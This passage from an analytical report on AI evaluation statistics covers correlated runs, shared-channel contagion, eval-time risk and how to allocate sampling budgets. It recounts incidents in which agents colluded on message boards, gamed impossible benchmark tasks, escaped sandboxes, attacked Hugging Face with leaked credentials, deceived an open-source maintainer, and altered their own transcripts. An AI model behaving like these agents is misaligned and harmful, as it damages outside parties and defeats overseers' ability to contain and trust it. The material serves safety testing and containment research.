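Even a tiny correlation matters when thousands of runs share the same setup. Suppose a tester launches 10,000 runs on a network that has a one-in-ten chance of being misconfigured. Each run has a one-in-1,000 chance of escaping if the network is misconfigured, and no chance otherwise.

Averaged over both possibilities, each run has a one-in-10,000 chance of escaping, so the expected number of escapes in 10,000 runs is 1. But the chance of seeing at least one is only 10%, compared with 63% for independent runs, because the network is sound nine times out of ten. The correlation between runs is only 0.0009, but across 10,000 runs that gives a design effect of 10, which reduces the effective sample size to 1,000.

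If the test is clean, the network was almost certainly configured correctly that time, but the next time someone sets one up, the chance of a misconfiguration is still one in ten.

### A discovery that spreads

Now suppose the network is sound but the runs share a channel, such as a folder they can all read. The 10,000 runs happen one after another, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out. The first run to find one leaves instructions in the channel, and each later run has a 50% chance of following them.

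The chance of at least one escape is still 63%, because the channel does nothing until somebody makes the first discovery. If that happens at run k, there are 10,000 − k runs left and half of them follow on average. The expected number of escapes is therefore

Σ p(1 − p)^(k−1) × [1 + (10,000 − k)/2] ≈ 1,840

where p is 0.0001 and the sum runs over every k from 1 to 10,000.

| 10,000 runs with | Chance of at least one escape | Expected escapes |
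|---|---|---|
| No links between them | 63% | 1 |
| A one-in-ten chance of a shared fault | 10% | 1 |
| A shared channel | 63% | about 1,800 |

Unlike the shared fault, the shared channel raises the expected number of escapes, because the chance that a run escapes rises from 0.01% for the first run to about 32% for the last.

The number of escapes also becomes very unpredictable. In 37% of such tests no agent escapes, and the rest average about 2,900 escapes. A tester who saw 3,000 and treated the runs as independent would report an escape rate of 30%, with a 95% interval of 29% to 31%. An isolated agent's true rate would be 3,000 times lower. The risk in deployment depends on whether the deployed agents can share what they find, so neither rate is the right forecast for every deployment.

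Dividing the runs among ten separate channels of 1,000 runs each would leave the 63% unchanged but cut the expected number of escapes to about 240, because a discovery could then spread only to the remaining runs in its own channel.

### Both problems in one test

The AISI test in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs involved both a common cause and contagion between runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a misconfigured prompt led agents in several runs to believe that the task had no solution within its permitted scope. One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them.

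AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs across all the models, but says these were not separate incidents. Most came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The interval of 10% to 36% for Mythos 5's rate assumed 43 independent runs, so it is too narrow. The broken prompt doesn't fully explain the behavior, because some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

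### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Contagion on a much larger scale led to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August, alongside METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research.

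#### Earlier signs

The behavior first appeared in training. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't reach. It looked for a way onto the internet by probing an internal service that supplied agents with software packages. The attempt failed, but the agent happened to leave a file on the service. On May 12, another agent needed a file it couldn't get and guessed that some other agent might have it, so it left a note on the service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

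The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By May 26, agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access.

In late June, agents in a cybersecurity test gained administrator control of the package service. A monitoring alert led responders to the test on June 27, and they found agents using the service to exchange messages. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Heavy agent activity brought the service down on July 4. OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased the messages, and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7. According to OpenAI, its incident response leaders did not yet know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

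#### From a request for help to an attack

The new tests ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program using one specified weakness. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but all could reach the same package service. On July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used the service to post a request for ideas. Six hours later, 76 agents had posted nearly 2,000 messages.

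About 1,200 agents eventually used this board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. They organized joint projects to get passing scores on impossible tasks, and some agents coordinated hundreds of others. Many aimed to find clues about how the benchmark graded answers in private datasets hosted on Hugging Face.

On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. The next morning, the same agent found a way to read data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of agents switched to the attack. About 700 took part in all. They ran their own code on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Many of the agents stopped running early on July 12, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own tests until July 20.

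The share of agents that joined depends on which agents we count. METR identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them joined, though some perhaps only briefly. The 700 participants were about 58% of the agents that ever used the board, and less than 4% of all agents launched if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. None of these figures is the probability that an isolated agent would attack an outside company, because most participants joined an attack that other agents had already made possible.

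### Impossible tasks as a common cause

ExploitGym's tasks use weaknesses found in real software, and some of these can crash a program but can't give an attacker control of it. The benchmark's creators estimate that only 60% to 70% of the tasks are solvable, according to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*. Thousands of agents may therefore have been given tasks they could pass only by cheating.

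OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in its version (22%) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as a solved one.

The 22% is lower than the 30% to 40% of tasks that the creators think are impossible. Their estimate may be too high for OpenAI's version, or some of the recorded solutions may not have used the specified weakness. OpenAI's version didn't check which weakness an agent had used.

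The agents had read the paper describing the benchmark and wrongly believed the grader would examine how they got their answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they worked out how to produce a correct answer to any task, but many kept looking for a way to make the answer appear legitimate. This mistaken belief was a second common cause, and it helped lead agents with many different tasks to seek the same information.

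METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as showing an interest in the grader and 21 as showing a wish to help other agents, though the investigators didn't check the labels in detail. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their instructions. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." That agent had a reason to cheat because the task was broken, and it found an example and a method on the message board.

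### How much the number of runs mattered

Launching more agents in OpenAI's tests created more chances for the first discovery, as in the formula for independent runs. But the discovery may not have been very unlikely, because a different group of agents had started a smaller board about five hours before the main one, and the agent that founded the main board didn't know about it. We can't estimate the discovery rate from these two boards, because once one existed, other agents could find it before inventing their own.

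Shared training may also have made the discovery more likely. OpenAI says it trained the research model behind most of the attack while the earlier board and internet access were available. Its review of one training run found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. Training sometimes rewarded such behavior. Replacing the package service in July erased the old messages but not anything the model had learned from using them.

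Isolating every July run would therefore have stopped behavior from spreading between them, but it would not have removed the common cause in their training. Tens of thousands of copies of one model don't provide that many independent tests of how models trained in other ways would behave.

Persistence also mattered. OpenAI had trained the research model to keep working on difficult problems, and some agents had large enough budgets to run for days. Agents with higher reasoning effort were more likely to join the board. Agents with impossible tasks may also run longer because they keep searching for a solution, so the higher participation on unsolved tasks could reflect the agents' frustration, their longer runs or both.

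Sharing also made the agents more capable. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help only other agents, because they would no longer be running when the results came in. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a long run. If so, testing isolated agents would underestimate what connected agents can do, no matter how many times the tester repeated the test. But METR also notes that the group never found a general way to fool the grader, and that some of the coordination may have distracted agents from their goals.

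OpenAI describes the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The scale of the attack was new, but these factors were not rare. Agents facing blocked tasks had built a message board in May, agents in a June test had used one while taking over the same service, and AISI's agents left each other messages in late July.

### Limits of the independent investigation

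The two reports don't separate the effects of sharing, persistence, training and the number of runs. That would require running comparable groups of agents with and without a shared channel, on solvable and impossible tasks, with model versions from before and after the May message board. OpenAI deactivated the research model after the incident and restricted access to it, so METR's team couldn't run even small experiments like this.

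The team's data also lacked a comparison group. Nearly all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts came from agents that had used the message board. The data left out the far larger number of agents that never found the board, so the team couldn't establish what distinguished the agents that joined from those that kept to their tasks.

Within that group, coverage was good by the end. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which covered only around 30% of the relevant activity. It later provided a much larger set, and a check of 100 random messages suggested that the agents in that set produced well over 95% of the board's traffic. Many transcripts still had small gaps, and agents had altered parts of at least 96 of them. The alterations the team found were small and obvious, but the team could not rule out subtler ones.

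METR investigated on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. It concentrated on July 7 to 13 and did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later attacks on OpenAI's own systems or the company's response. The account of how the behavior arose in training therefore comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR says the company removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free model access from OpenAI. It acknowledges that wanting companies to keep inviting outside investigators affected some of its editorial decisions, but it stands by its findings.

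The investigators had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and classify the transcripts. The figure of about 700 attackers comes from one of these searches. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

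## When does the test itself become a source of harm?

The attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's four incidents all happened during safety tests. When testers give a capable agent working tools and thousands of attempts, the test can cause the kind of harm they hope to prevent. *Eval-time risk* is the chance that this happens.

A simple model of it multiplies three numbers:

expected harmful events = n × p × c

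Here n is the number of runs, p is the chance that a run includes a dangerous attempt, and c is the chance that containment fails to stop an attempt before it reaches real people or systems. Containment includes the sandbox, the network rules and any monitor that can step in in time.

Suppose n is 100,000, p is one in 10,000 and c is 1%. The test should produce about ten attempts and 0.1 harmful events. If containment fails independently at each attempt, the chance of at least one harmful event is

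1 − (1 − pc)^n = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%

and there will rarely be more than one. But suppose there is a 1% chance that the sandbox has a hidden flaw that lets every attempt through, and that otherwise it stops them all. The chance of any harm is then only about 1%, but about ten harmful events would occur together.

Real sandboxes are often closer to the second case, because testers start every run from the same configuration. A single blocked attempt rules out a flaw that would let everything through. But if no agent has ever tried to get out, even 100,000 clean runs provide no evidence about c, and the next model may be the first to try. AISI had allowed internet access in its cyber tests because it judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it didn't revisit this judgment quickly enough as models improved.

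### Testing without safeguards

Released models usually run behind classifiers, programs that read inputs and outputs and block prohibited activity such as writing malware. Testers often switch these off, because if a classifier blocks every attack, the test doesn't show what the model could do for someone who got around the classifier.

Switching off the classifiers raises p, because runs that a classifier would have stopped now continue to a dangerous action. It also raises severity, because an agent that can write and use working exploits can do more damage with each action. If p rose tenfold and the average damage per event fivefold, the expected damage from the same number of runs would rise 50-fold.

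Cyber tests add to the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that these tests favor persistence and creativity in working around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. The models in the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July had safety training but no classifiers. Testers sometimes use "helpful-only" versions, which have neither, and p would presumably be higher for those.

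### When the internet is already open

The incidents differ in whether the agent had to get past a barrier. Anthropic's July incidents took place in an environment run by Irregular, a security testing company. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, attributes that environment's live internet connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

According to OpenAI (2026), a misconfiguration in Irregular's environment also gave OpenAI's models internet access. In one exercise, the fictional target's name matched a real domain. The model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the simulation, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's data, but its audit was still under way when OpenAI published.

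In its test, AISI deliberately gave agents an open internet connection because they needed to download tools and AISI wanted conditions close to those of a human attacker. It ran seven models a total of 122 times on simulated networks. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack but didn't explain how they could use the internet.

The worst actions came from Mythos 5. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, looked up its maintainers, and used several fake identities to pressure one of them to approve the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people files and messages meant to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no real-world harm from the incident.

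GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions, both in the same run. It reused a GitHub access token that another lab's agent had left in public, and it exposed a server containing exploit code to the internet, though the server setup didn't work.

Ten of the 122 runs included unsanctioned actions, as many as the worked example would produce in 100,000 runs. A small test can therefore carry a large eval-time risk if p is high. The network did not block these actions, so the outcome depended on people outside AISI. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

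AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through the anonymity network Tor on July 28, three days after the behavior began. The agent was using Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions. If GitHub had not restricted the agent, the activity might have continued for longer. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of being alerted.

### When the agent gets past a barrier

In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, the test environment had no direct internet access. Fortune (2026) reported that the models broke out through a previously unknown vulnerability.

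OpenAI described a milder case from an internal coding evaluation, in a passage quoted by the newsletter thezvi. The task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark that rewards training a small language model in fewer steps. OpenAI had told the model to post results only to the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. After finding a real improvement, the model followed the benchmark's instructions, got around sandbox restrictions meant to block outside access, and posted its result publicly. It attacked no one, but the same skill could have served a more harmful purpose.

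In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behavior on real systems:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in Claude's web-fetching tool

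Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal impact and considers them much less serious than the July incidents. The report covers ordinary internal use as well as evaluations, so the cases can't all count toward the risk from running evaluations.

| Case | Internet access | What got past the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Open by mistake | Nothing needed to |
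| AISI | Open on purpose | Nothing needed to, though the agent evaded limits on GitHub |
| NanoGPT evaluation | Restricted | The agent worked around the sandbox restrictions |
| Hugging Face | No direct access | Agents exploited an unknown vulnerability |
| OpenAI training task, September | Blocked, with a gap | The agent found and used the gap |

The September case involves both kinds of failure. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes an agent working on a training task involving search. The agent used a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. The operators had left this gap by mistake, but the agent still had to discover that it could carry messages.

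Open connections and active escapes need different remedies. Operators can find an open connection by checking the configuration before each test, and this works equally well whatever the model's ability. The chance of an active escape depends on the agent, so a sandbox that contained one model may not contain its successor. When Anthropic searched recent internal evaluations of pre-release models, it found no agent that had broken out of the company's own sandbox system to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

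### Adding layers

Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. A second barrier helps most if the two fail independently. But two barriers can share a weakness, such as unpatched software, just as the separately written programs failed on the same inputs.

Nested sandboxes, as in SandboxEscapeBench and Siren, let testers count escapes from the inner sandbox without exposing anyone outside, as long as the outer sandbox holds.

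Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to have the model under test try to break out of the sandbox before the real evaluation begins. The model must stop and report if it succeeds. This preliminary test should run under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Because some evaluations involve thousands of runs, Anthropic wants the preliminary test to be long as well.

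In the worked example, the agent is expected to make about ten escape attempts, so keeping the chance of harm below 1% requires c, the chance that an attempt succeeds, to be below about 0.1%. By the rule of three, supporting that bound with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent escape attempts with no success. Those attempts must also be at least as good as any the agent would make in the actual evaluation.

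Simulated services, such as a copy of a package registry or the invented results in Anthropic's replays, reduce exposure further, but the machines running the simulation still need protection.

This makes some otherwise reckless tests possible. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where cheating could earn rewards, then placed it in scenarios based partly on the summer's incidents. Another language model simulated all the tool results. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. None of the ordinary models Anthropic compared it with behaved as badly.

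Anthropic asks evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves a connection open by mistake, the first wording still prohibits its use, while the second becomes false and gives the agent a reason to treat real systems as simulated. Evaluators should also confirm that the task has a solution, since an agent that can't reach its target may look for another target.

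### Blocking and halting

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it began reviewing transcripts. Before resuming internal tests, it added a classifier to flag aggressive probing, escape attempts and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks any flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic had previously monitored some high-risk tests live, but it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests ended.

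A live monitor lowers c only for attempts it recognizes. The earlier monitor that flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI run would have been a poor final safeguard. OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying a small set of environments where a model had misbehaved during internal use. OpenAI reports that the new monitoring caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and that the ones it missed were all low severity. In one missed case, the model connected to other live machines under its owner's name and tried to connect to colleagues' machines without a good reason.

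Halting a test after the first hit limits the damage, but what counts as a hit makes a big difference. The table uses the worked example and assumes that runs happen one after another and that the halt is immediate:

| When the test stops | Independent failures: chance of harm | Expected events | Hidden flaw: chance of harm | Expected events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After all 100,000 runs | 9.5% | 0.10 | 1% | 0.10 |
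| After the first harmful event | 9.5% | 0.095 | 1% | 0.01 |
| After the first attempt, even if contained | 1% | 0.01 | 1% | 0.01 |

Stopping the test once harm occurs helps only if there is a shared flaw, because it then prevents the other nine events. Stopping at the first attempt helps whether or not there is a shared flaw, because containment has to stop only one attempt instead of ten. Stopping this early requires a monitor that can detect attempts even when they fail.

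Stopping the test at the first attempt makes the estimate of p less precise. If that attempt comes at run 10,000, the exact 95% interval for p is about one in 400,000 to one in 2,700. Testers can narrow the interval by pausing instead, checking that containment worked, and then continuing.

The delay before a halt also matters. If the 100,000 runs are spread over ten days, attempts come about once a day, and a delay of two and a half hours would allow only about 0.1 more on average. If all the runs start together and finish within two hours, the same delay means the halt comes too late to stop any of them. Starting runs in batches of 1,000 avoids this, because a batch that contains one attempt will contain only about 0.1 others on average.

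In OpenAI's September incident, monitoring detected the outside connection within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. Detection therefore accounted for little of the delay. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 and added two independent layers to block such connections.

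By November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it was training its frontier models without live internet access. 日本時事新聞 lists three layers of isolation: a sandbox with limited permissions, a virtual machine around the workload, and network and cloud boundaries that cut the whole computing cluster off from the internet. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, it alerts security staff and stops the job automatically.

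A separate system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system covers every research workload that generates model output, including evaluations, and stops the output if the control system fails. It acts in the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function. 日本時事新聞 attributes the delay to servers temporarily storing their permission to continue.

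The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act. Halting the model also can't undo what it has already done. A program it has started may keep running, and people may already have installed a malicious package.

OpenAI keeps testing the barriers with its strongest models. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Finding these routes in a controlled search is useful, but it also suggests that the original barriers would not have held against an agent of similar ability that kept trying to get past them.

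### Less exposure or more information

Running fewer tests reduces eval-time risk but makes it more likely that a dangerous behavior goes unnoticed until after release. Suppose a model with p of one in 10,000 will complete a million runs after release, and 10% of its dangerous attempts there will cause harm. Without a fix, it would cause about ten harmful events. If one attempt during testing is enough for the developer to find and fix the problem, the expected total is

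npc + (1 − p)^n × 10

where the first term is harm during the test and the second is harm after release.

| Test runs | Chance of missing the behavior | Expected harm in the test | Expected harm after release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.001 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.01 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 69,000 | 0.1% | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.10 | 0.0005 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | effectively 0 | 1.0 | effectively 0 | 1.0 |

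The total is lowest at about 69,000 runs. Testing too little raises the total much more here than testing somewhat too much, because c is only 1% and many more runs will follow after release.

Tighter isolation can also hide the behavior. Suppose cutting off the internet brings c to zero but also lowers p during the test to one in a million, because the environment looks artificial or offers fewer temptations. A test of 100,000 runs would then miss the behavior about 90% of the time. The isolation would prevent 0.1 harmful events during testing, but about nine would still happen after release.

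AISI's test is good evidence for making tests realistic. Its agents deceived strangers and left messages for one another, and AISI had not expected behavior that extensive or severe. Designers have to think of a maintainer who reviews code before they can simulate one. Anthropic's researchers knew which dangerous situations to recreate largely because something had already gone wrong on the real internet.

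One argument for restraint is that the people exposed to the risk never agreed to take part. The website's operators and the project's maintainer received no information in advance and had no say in the safeguards. Tests also use unreleased models with their protections switched off, so an accident during testing may be much worse than one after release. In the example, if each harmful event during testing were 100 times as severe, the best number of runs would fall to about 23,000, and at 1,000 times, even the first run would not be worth the risk.

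The benefit may also be smaller than assumed in the example. Anthropic considers the behavior in its incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack. If that is right, some of these tests create a danger that ordinary users would rarely have faced. The tests could still provide valuable information about the risk from criminals who would give such instructions, but the relevant measure there is Claude's ability, which testers can often assess on simulated targets.

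The companies and AISI have chosen somewhat different compromises. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations after the October cases. Anthropic's August guidance for outside evaluators made isolation the default but allowed exceptions, depending on whether testers could reliably detect and stop an agent that went out of bounds. AISI will now require a reason for each decision to allow internet access, and is building finer network controls and live monitoring to keep its tests realistic.

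Testers can avoid much of the conflict if they can stop at the first attempt. In the example, expected harm during testing would then never exceed about 0.01 events, however many runs they planned, and they would still almost certainly find the behavior in 100,000 runs. But they have to recognize the attempt in time, and AISI took three days to do so. Unless a monitor has caught planted attempts in the same environment, testers have little basis for assuming that they can safely leave a live internet connection open.

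## How should a sampling budget be spent and reported?

Cost and containment both limit how many runs a tester can make. A team with 10,000 runs could send 10,000 prompts once each or ten prompts 1,000 times each, and the two tests would measure different things. Broadwater describes standard safety benchmarks as favoring breadth, with many prompts and one to three runs of each. Broadwater proposes complementing them with depth, which means repeating each prompt many times. The approach is modeled on how engineers run electronics hot or at high voltage to expose faults sooner.

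### More prompts or more runs

Suppose a tester draws M prompts at random from the population of interest and runs each one K times. The variance of the measured average failure rate is

Var = σ_b²/M + σ_w²/(MK)

The between-prompt variance, σ_b², measures how much p varies across prompts. The within-prompt variance, σ_w², is the average of p(1 − p) over the prompts. Running the same prompts more times reduces only the within-prompt contribution to the variance of the estimate, while adding prompts reduces both contributions.

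In the earlier example with failure rates spread as Beta(0.3, 3), the average rate is 9.1%, σ_b² is 0.019 and σ_w² is 0.063. The table shows four ways to spend 10,000 runs:

| Prompts × runs each | Typical error in the average rate | Chance of catching a given prompt with p = 1 in 1,000 | Prompts seen to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 × 1 | 0.3 points | 0.1% | 909 |
| 1,000 × 10 | 0.5 points | 1.0% | 373 |
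| 100 × 100 | 1.4 points | 9.5% | 67 |
| 10 × 1,000 | 4.4 points | 63% | 8 |

If new prompts cost nothing, running each one once gives the most precise estimate of the average failure rate and finds the largest number of failing prompts. But a single run gives almost no information about how often a particular prompt fails. A company that plans to use one system prompt with a million customers needs to run that prompt many times to find a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

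New prompts often do cost something, especially for agents, whose tasks can take days to build. If preparing a task costs as much as C runs of it, the most precise average for a given total cost comes from

K = √(C × σ_w²/σ_b²)

With C = 100, this gives about 18 runs per task in the example. If the tester cares only about a fixed set of prompts and not the population they were drawn from, the first term of the variance disappears and only the total number of runs matters.

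### A shallow pass first

With adaptive allocation, a tester can run every prompt a few times, then spend the remaining budget on the prompts where failures seem most likely. The tester can judge this from early failures and, for prompts with none yet, from their resemblance to prompts that did fail.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested the second guide in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*. They ran all 5,694 AIR-BENCH prompts five times on each of two models, then used a separate set of 150 runs per prompt to see which prompts with no failures in the first five runs would fail.

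| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure in 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure in 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |
| Hidden failures: clean in 5 runs, failed in 150 | 790 | 214 |

The extra runs barely moved the average, but they doubled the number of failing prompts for Qwen and more than tripled it for Gemma.

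To predict the hidden failures, the researchers turned each prompt into an embedding (a list of numbers representing its meaning) and added 35 simple text measures, such as length and readability. They trained XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, on the five-run results to predict which kinds of prompt tend to fail. They scored each prompt with a model trained only on prompts with different underlying intents, then used the scores to rank the prompts that had been clean in all five runs.

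For Qwen, the riskiest tenth of the list held 201 hidden failures among 493 prompts, or 25.4% of the total, compared with the 10% that random choice would find. For Gemma it held 40 among 561, or 18.7%. A perfect ranking would have found 62% of Qwen's hidden failures and all of Gemma's. The next table compares several ways of choosing the tenth, as multiples of what random choice finds:

| Ranking method | Qwen | Gemma |
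|---|---|---|
| Longest prompts first | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| Average similarity to the five most similar failing prompts | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| Share of failures among the 20 most similar prompts | 2.31 | 1.82 |
| Logistic regression | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| XGBoost, embedding and text | 2.54 | 1.87 |
| XGBoost, all features | 2.50 | 2.06 |

Looking up similar prompts did nearly as well as the trained model, so a tester can get most of the benefit very simply.

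Random choice is a weak comparison, though. Following up Qwen's riskiest tenth took about 74,000 runs, enough to give every clean prompt 15 more. Under a beta distribution that roughly matches Qwen's counts, this even split would have found about 320 hidden failures instead of 201. A prompt's first few extra runs are the most likely to produce its first failure, so 150 runs on one prompt have sharply diminishing returns. To find as many failing prompts as possible, a better use of the ranking would be to give risky prompts perhaps three or four times as many runs as the rest.

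The judge's errors also limit what the study can show. The judge agreed with a human reviewer on 80% of 200 responses, and about a fifth of its flags were wrong. A prompt counted as a hidden failure if it was flagged once in 150 runs, so some of these failures are probably false alarms, and the ranking may partly predict the judge's errors. On a second benchmark, StrongREJECT, the top tenth also did better than chance, but each comparison had only 2 to 21 hidden failures. Broadwater and Broadwater warn that a low score doesn't establish that a prompt is safe, and they haven't tested the ranking on real traffic.

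Adaptive allocation can also save runs when only the worst prompts matter. The Gumbel-tail forecast uses only the ten highest elicitation probabilities, so Jones and colleagues suggest that testers stop sampling prompts that are unlikely to reach the top ten, although they didn't try this themselves.

When a tester chooses prompts by their early results, those results become unreliable estimates, because sampling noise inflates the highest ones. The tester should therefore use the early runs to choose prompts and only the later runs to measure them. Even then, the average over the chosen prompts doesn't represent the whole benchmark.

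### Dividing a red-teaming budget

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, often with another model writing the attacks. A strong attacker model writes better prompts, but a cheap one can write many more for the same money. Jones and colleagues tested whether they could use their forecasts to choose between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku as the attacker.

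The forecaster started with 100 to 1,000 prompts each from Haiku and Sonnet. The remaining budget could buy either 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from Haiku or, depending on the assumed price, a tenth to a hundredth as many from Sonnet. The forecaster had to predict which purchase would contain the most effective prompt. In one example, Sonnet's prompts were more effective, and the effectiveness of its strongest prompt rose faster as more were sampled, but the forecast correctly favored buying ten times as many prompts from Haiku.

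Across 223 combinations of test size, budget and price, choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more frequent winner. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two worst-case risks differed by more than a factor of 100, which is when a wrong choice matters most. The 54% isn't a fair baseline for the 79%, because it covers all the combinations.

A gain of nine percentage points over a fixed rule is modest. One source of error may be that the forecasts tend to be too high, and more so the further they extrapolate. Haiku's larger number of prompts always requires the longer extrapolation, which could bias the choice toward Haiku.

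### Searching for bad inputs

A tester can also use the budget to run an optimizer that repeatedly revises a prompt to make the behavior more likely, or to fine-tune the model to bring the behavior out. Both methods can expose failures that resampling ordinary prompts would almost never reach. But Jones and colleagues point out that an optimizer can settle on a mediocre prompt and miss a better one.

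Search and resampling can rank the same dangers very differently. Suppose a search finds a string of text that triggers a harmful response 90% of the time, but that ordinary users would send only once in 10 billion messages. At ChatGPT's 2.5 billion messages a day, the string would cause harm about once every four or five days. If every prompt instead had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a harmful response, harm would occur 2,500 times a day, but a search for the single worst prompt would miss this risk.

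Resampling, by contrast, measures the second failure well but would need billions of prompts to find the first. Past traffic also does not reliably predict how often people will use a jailbreak once someone has published it.

Search and repeated sampling work best in sequence. Search finds a dangerous prompt or situation, and repeated runs then measure how often the model misbehaves in it.

### Stopping at the first hit

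Testers often stop once they have seen the behavior, to save money or because safety requires a halt. If the first hit comes on run N, the obvious estimate of p is 1/N. On average this is too high, because its expected value is

E(1/N) = −p ln(p) / (1 − p)

If a team samples until the behavior first appears and then reports one divided by the number of runs, its estimate will be too high on average. For a true rate of one in 1,000, the average estimate is 0.69%, about seven times too high. For one in 10,000, it is about nine times too high. Most of the error comes from teams that happen to see the behavior early. At a true rate of one in 1,000, a tenth of teams would see it within about 105 runs and report a rate of nearly 1% or more.

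A valid alternative is to keep going until a fixed number of hits, r, and then estimate

p = (r − 1)/(N − 1)

where N is the total number of runs. The final run is a hit by design, so the formula leaves it out. This estimate is correct on average for any r of at least 2, and for small p its relative error is about 1/√(r − 2), or 35% for ten hits. If the tenth hit comes on run 100,000, the estimate is 0.009% and the exact 95% interval is 0.0048% to 0.017%.

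The tester also needs a maximum number of runs, since the test would otherwise never end if the behavior never occurred. If the test reaches the maximum first, the estimate is hits divided by runs, and the combined procedure is still correct on average.

Waiting for ten hits may be unacceptable when each hit is an attempted attack. A team that must stop at the first hit can still report an exact confidence interval, though it will be very wide.

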